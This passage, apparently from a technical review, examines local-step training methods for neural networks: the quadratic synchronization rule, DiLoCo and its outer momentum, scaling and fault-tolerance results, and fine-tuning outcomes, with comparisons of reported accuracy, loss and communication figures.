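### The Quadratic Synchronization Rule

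If the benefit depends on ηH, then H should rise as the learning rate falls. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning*, proposed setting it at the start of each round to

H = max(H_base, ⌊(α/η)²⌋).

H_base is the minimum number of local steps, α is a constant to tune, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With α = 0.2 and H_base = 4, the rule gives H = 4 at η = 0.1, H = 16 at η = 0.05 and H = 400 at η = 0.01. During warm-up, H is fixed at the value it takes right after warm-up.

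The quadratic rule makes H proportional to 1/η² because of how the drift depends on ηH. If H is constant, ηH shrinks with the learning rate and the extra drift disappears. If H is proportional to 1/η, ηH and the extra drift stay constant. Under the quadratic rule, ηH grows as η falls, and the drift approaches its maximum of K times the usual strength. In ImageNet tests, the quadratic rule beat the 1/η schedule, which beat a constant H. Making H proportional to 1/η³ brought no consistent further gain.

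The main experiments trained ResNet-152 with SGD and the vision transformer ViT-B with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. At a global batch of 4,096, the rule raised ViT-B's accuracy from 79.86% to 80.98% and cut training on 16 GPUs from 26.7 to 20.2 hours. ResNet-152 gained about 0.7 points. Training loss was higher with the rule than without it, so better optimization does not explain the gains.

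At a global batch of 16,384, on 64 GPUs, the results were more mixed:

| Network and H_base | Synchronized accuracy (%) | Constant H accuracy (%) | Quadratic rule accuracy (%) | Communication with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 2 | 79.20 | 78.67 | 79.27 | 42.8% |
| ResNet-152, 4 | 79.20 | 78.34 | 78.65 | 21.9% |
| ViT-B, 4 | 78.52 | 77.83 | 79.36 | 16.1% |
| ViT-B, 8 | 78.52 | 77.62 | 78.26 | 9.8% |

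Communication is measured relative to synchronizing at every step. In the best case, ViT-B with H_base = 4, the rule raised test accuracy by 0.84 points and cut training time from 8.6 to 5.5 hours. This recovered about three fifths of the accuracy that synchronized training lost when the batch size rose from 4,096 to 16,384, but accuracy stayed below the 79.86% that synchronized training reached at the smaller batch size. For ResNet-152, the rule at best matched the accuracy of synchronized training.

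The rule improved ViT-B's accuracy at batch sizes of both 4,096 and 16,384, but it did not make accuracy less sensitive to batch size. When the batch grew from 4,096 to 16,384, accuracy fell by 1.34 points with synchronized training and 1.62 points with the rule. The rule therefore works more like a general regularizer than a specific cure for large batches.

Tuning may account for some of the differences. For ResNet-152 at the larger batch, Gu and colleagues tried peak learning rates of 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the baselines. The highest did best, so an even higher rate might have improved the baselines. They also report that the rule may not bring noticeable gains for smaller models with shorter training, and leave language-model pretraining to future work.

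A schedule can also respond to the progress of training rather than to the learning rate. *CurvaDion* (2025) describes a method that synchronizes more often in phases critical to optimization. Perplexity stayed near 29 across a range of settings with this method, but worsened from 32.09 at H = 10 to 35.18 at H = 250 with fixed schedules. This result supports varying H during training, but it concerns how well the model learns at all rather than a large-batch generalization gap.

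### An outside test, and explicit regularization

Dimlioglu and Choromanska tested the quadratic rule as a baseline for their own method, which pushes workers apart to find wider minima. The table gives test error, so lower is better. The local methods use H = 4 or H_base = 4, and the transformer uses AdamW instead of SGD.

| Network and dataset | Synchronized error (%) | Constant H error (%) | Quadratic rule error (%) |
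|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.33 | 4.36 | 4.32 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 19.10 | 19.03 | 18.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.83 | 24.11 | 23.49 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 23.33 | 22.11 | 21.54 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 33.61 | 33.91 | 33.83 |

The rule beat a constant H in every row, which supports the idea that H should grow as the learning rate falls. It clearly beat synchronized training only for PyramidNet and ResNet-101, and the ResNet-101 result may be partly due to a weak baseline, since the synchronized network was only half a point better than the much smaller ResNet-50. The transformer did slightly worse with the rule than with synchronized training, whereas Gu and colleagues reported large gains on ViT-B. The transformer's error was over 33%, compared with about 20% for their ViT-B, which suggests that the two training recipes differed greatly.

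If local steps help by regularizing the network, other regularizers might give the same benefit without local steps. Dimlioglu and Choromanska also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima by computing each gradient at a nearby point with higher loss. With eight workers synchronizing at every step, SAM reduced PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 from 19.10% to 16.68%. The quadratic rule's lowest error was 17.77%. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so they trained with SAM for half as many epochs to keep the computation equal.

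This fits Shallue and colleagues' finding that label smoothing offset the disadvantage of large batches on ImageNet. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping et al., 2021) defends the broader position. Local steps are therefore probably one of several ways to recover the lost accuracy, with the added advantage of reducing communication.

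## How does DiLoCo build on local SGD, and does the accuracy claim carry over?

For language models, reducing communication became the main reason to use local steps. The best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), adds an outer optimizer, which uses the workers' averaged weight change to update the shared model. Lin and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this.

### Momentum and hierarchy before DiLoCo

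Local SGD sets the shared model to the average of the workers' weights. An alternative is to treat the averaged change as a gradient and apply momentum to it, so that changes from earlier rounds still affect the current one. Lin and colleagues combined this "global momentum" with ordinary momentum of 0.9 on each worker, training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten GPUs. Test accuracy was 92.41% without global momentum, 92.54% with a value of 0.3 and 91.32% with 0.6. It fell to 18.76% at 0.7. At 0.95 it was 10.11%, about chance for ten classes. They left further study of the combination to future work. The workers synchronized after every step, so the test did not cover global momentum with H above 1.

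Wang and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method called slow momentum, which updates an extra momentum term only when the workers average their models. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues added it to local SGD on ImageNet and found that it consistently improved accuracy. The method needs no extra communication, because each worker can compute the term from the averages it already receives.

Lin and colleagues also proposed hierarchical local SGD for clusters with fast links within groups of GPUs and slow links between groups. Workers take H local steps, then average their models within their group. After a set number of group averages, all workers average together. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, 16 GPUs averaged globally every 16 steps. Also averaging at every step within two groups of eight raised accuracy from 91.18% to 92.14%, but doing so within eight groups of two lowered it to 90.02%,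 so the benefit depended on having large groups.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to train one language model on several computing clusters with slow links between them. Each cluster counts as one worker, and the devices inside it can still synchronize at every step. A round of training has four steps:

1. Each worker k copies the shared weights, w.
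2. It makes H updates on its own share of the data with AdamW and arrives at weights wₖ. The usual value of H is 500.
3. The workers average their weight changes: Δ = (1/K) Σₖ (w − wₖ).
4. The outer optimizer updates a running sum of past changes, b, and then the shared weights:

b ← μ·b + Δ

w ← w − η_out·(μ·b + Δ)

The rule in step 4 is Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest change extra weight. With μ = 0 and η_out = 1, it sets w to the plain average of the workers' weights, so DiLoCo becomes local SGD with AdamW in place of SGD.

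Douillard and colleagues use μ = 0.9 and η_out = 0.7. In the first round b equals Δ, so the shared model moves 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times as far as the workers' average did. If every round produced the same Δ, the move would grow towards 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 times Δ. Outer momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions the workers keep following and damps changes that keep reversing. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging and Adam both performed poorly as outer optimizers in their tests.

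Douillard and colleagues trace DiLoCo's design to federated learning and list slow momentum among the inspirations for its outer optimizer. They cite Lin and colleagues for using local SGD to improve generalization with large batches, and for a finding that DiLoCo's results contradict. DiLoCo's two levels of synchronization resemble hierarchical local SGD, but Douillard and colleagues do not name it as an influence.

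### The main result and the starting checkpoint

The main experiment used a transformer with 150 million parameters (weights) and C4, a large collection of web text. One worker trained the model for 24,000 steps. From that checkpoint, eight workers each made another 64,000 steps with H = 500. The table compares this run with other ways to continue from the same checkpoint:

| Training after the checkpoint | Synchronizations | Relative time | Relative data | Perplexity |
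|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Mini-batch training, batch 8 times as large | 64,000 | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 128 | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many updates | 0 | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

The runs in the last three rows processed the same amount of text, so they closely parallel Lin and colleagues' comparison of large batches, local steps and small batches. DiLoCo closed about half of the perplexity gap between the large-batch and small-batch runs, while synchronizing 500 times less often than the large-batch run.

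But the large-batch baseline may be weak. Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimizer but left the other optimization settings unchanged, so the large batch may have used a learning rate suited to a batch one eighth its size. Shallue and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier studies of large batches.

This experiment resembles post-local SGD because it starts from a checkpoint, but DiLoCo does not need one. When Douillard and colleagues started DiLoCo from random weights and kept the total at 88,000 steps, perplexity was only about 0.1 worse. They write that this contradicts Lin and colleagues and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, who had found that local steps hurt early in training. The conflict is limited, since the earlier studies trained image classifiers with SGD. The run from random weights also used more computation, because eight workers instead of one carried out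 the first 24,000 steps. Still, because DiLoCo needs no synchronized phase, it avoids the limit that this phase places on post-local SGD's communication savings.

Increasing H from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, and Douillard and colleagues noted that leading language models were about a thousand times larger.

### Communication savings in larger models

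Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters, all trained from random weights. Their comparison is stricter than the original one. The workers divide a single global batch between them, so DiLoCo and mini-batch training process the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words). For models up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method. For the larger models, they extrapolated these settings from the smaller ones. The table shows the loss on unseen text with H = 30:

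| Parameters | Mini-batch | DiLoCo, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

DiLoCo with two workers was 0.5% worse than mini-batch training at 90 million parameters and 0.2% better at 10 billion. With four workers it was still 0.3% worse at 10 billion. The drop in performance from communicating less is therefore small and shrinks as models grow, but it increases with the number of workers.

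Total communication fell by a factor of more than 100. Synchronizing every 30 steps accounts for a factor of 30, and the rest presumably comes from DiLoCo's larger batches, which require fewer steps. Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast the links between sites would need to be for a 10-billion-parameter model to spend half its training time computing. Mini-batch training needed 104.8 gigabits per second, DiLoCo with H = 50 needed 3.0, and DiLoCo with H = 300 needed 0.5. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the requirement fell from 126.5 to 0.7 with H = 300. These figures cover only speed, because they did not train the larger model to check its loss.

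Across values of H from 1 to 300, H = 1 gave the highest loss for every model. Above H = 1, loss rose slowly with H, and more slowly for larger models. Lin and colleagues tested global momentum only at H = 1, so they may have rejected a useful method because they tried it at its worst setting.

Workers in DiLoCo still have to wait for the slowest one at each synchronization. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google, 2026) removes this wait. It divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronizes one piece at each step. A central program combines that piece from whichever workers are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more tokens, and sends the result back while training continues.

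They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight workers. To test reliability, they simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. Mini-batch training spent 58% of the cluster's time on useful work, even though it could continue without the failed chips, while the decoupled method spent 88%. Mini-batch training averaged 69.7 on text benchmarks and 59.4 on image benchmarks, compared with 69.8 and 58.6 for the decoupled method. The decoupled method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

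The decoupled method can also use hardware that is available only some of the time. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, temporarily doubling the number of workers cut training time by 25% with the decoupled method but lengthened it by 2% with mini-batch training. Without failures, the decoupled method matched mini-batch training on benchmarks for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The communication claim for local steps thus holds up well in language models, at least up to about 10 billion parameters.

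### Why the accuracy claim is harder to transfer

Lin and colleagues trained their networks on each CIFAR image hundreds of times, so the networks could fit the training images better than new ones. Language-model pretraining usually makes only one or a few passes over its text. If each batch is new to the model, the loss on that batch before the update also estimates the loss on unseen text. Training and test loss can then hardly diverge, so there is little overfitting for extra noise to prevent.

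Large batches can still harm pretraining by slowing optimization, since a fixed amount of text then allows fewer updates. In Charles and colleagues' experiments, doubling or quadrupling the batch made mini-batch training much worse but had little effect on DiLoCo with one worker. By their fitted formulas, the best global batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 1.7 times as large for DiLoCo with one worker as for mini-batch training, 2.5 times as large with two workers, and 3.5 times with eight. Going from two workers to eight therefore multiplies the best global batch by only 1.4, so each worker's batch has to shrink.

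This tolerance of large batches resembles what Lin and colleagues claimed for post-local SGD, but much of it appears with a single worker. DiLoCo with one worker also had a lower loss than mini-batch training at every model size, and adding workers never lowered the loss further. These single-worker gains cannot come from averaging across workers, or from the extra drift towards flat minima in Gu and colleagues' theory, which disappears when K = 1.

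### Gains from outer momentum alone

In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Rao and colleagues (2025) studied DiLoCo with a single worker. They found that DiLoCo performed best with one worker and a moderate number of local steps, and attributed its strength mainly to Nesterov momentum applied to the accumulated weight change. In their large-scale runs, AdamW alone needed roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

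Other results suggest a smaller gain. In *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2026) found that single-worker DiLoCo needed at most 6.3% fewer steps than AdamW to reach the same final loss on a 160-million-parameter model. Kallusky and colleagues had reported 22% fewer steps on a 300-million-parameter model. The two studies used different models, training lengths and AdamW settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

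Defazio and colleagues argue that the outer update does not need to wait for a block of local steps. Their method, generalized primal averaging, keeps rapidly changing weights z and a slowly moving average x. At each step it computes the gradient at a point y between them, uses that gradient to update z, and then moves x slightly towards z:

y = μ_y·x + (1 − μ_y)·z

x ← μ_x·x + (1 − μ_x)·z

Setting μ_y to about 0.9 and μ_x to 0.9^(1/32) ≈ 0.9967 imitates DiLoCo with momentum 0.9 and H = 32. The average still keeps 90% of its old value over 32 steps, but it changes smoothly instead of in one jump. This method reached AdamW's loss in 8.7% fewer steps at 160 million parameters, 10.1% fewer at 1 billion and 9.6% fewer at 8 billion.

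In DiLoCo, H controls both how long workers train apart and how often momentum acts. A larger H can therefore improve the loss through better momentum even if training apart for longer does harm. Varying only H cannot separate the two effects.

Defazio and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, which is closer to the setup Lin and colleagues used. Their method was 7% faster than AdamW at a batch size of 4,096 and 25.5% faster at 16,384. So averaging a single worker's weights over time can be especially useful at large batch sizes, even without local SGD.

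Outer momentum may also act as a regularizer when data repeat. Kallusky and colleagues trained a small language model for 1,750 steps and gradually reduced the amount of distinct text, until the model made ten passes over the same data. Loss on unseen text rose more slowly with outer momentum than without it. This fits the idea that regularization matters more when a model sees the same examples repeatedly, but the effect again appeared with only one worker.

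### Performance after fine-tuning

Models with similar pretraining loss may not respond equally well to later training. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this with nanochat, an open-source project for training a small chatbot from start to finish. They pretrained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers and H = 100, then trained it on dialogue and practice tasks. Another version used DiLoCo for pretraining and switched back to mini-batch training for the later stages.

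| Final test accuracy (%) | Mini-batch throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 43.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 |

Guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so both models pretrained with DiLoCo had learned almost nothing that these tests measure. Returning to mini-batch training did not help. Acker and colleagues attribute the failure to irreversible "representation drift", in which the workers' internal representations of text diverge and no longer combine well. They did not measure those representations, so this remains a hypothesis.

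Poor tuning is at least as likely an explanation for the nanochat result. DiLoCo's pretraining loss in that run was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with mini-batch training. Charles and colleagues found a difference of only 0.045 at the same model size and number of workers, although they used different data and synchronized every 30 steps instead of every 100. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained larger models, also with eight workers, and reported that their method did not impair later training. The nanochat result is therefore weak evidence of a general flaw in DiLoCo, but a good reason to test models after fine-tuning as well as compare their pretraining loss.
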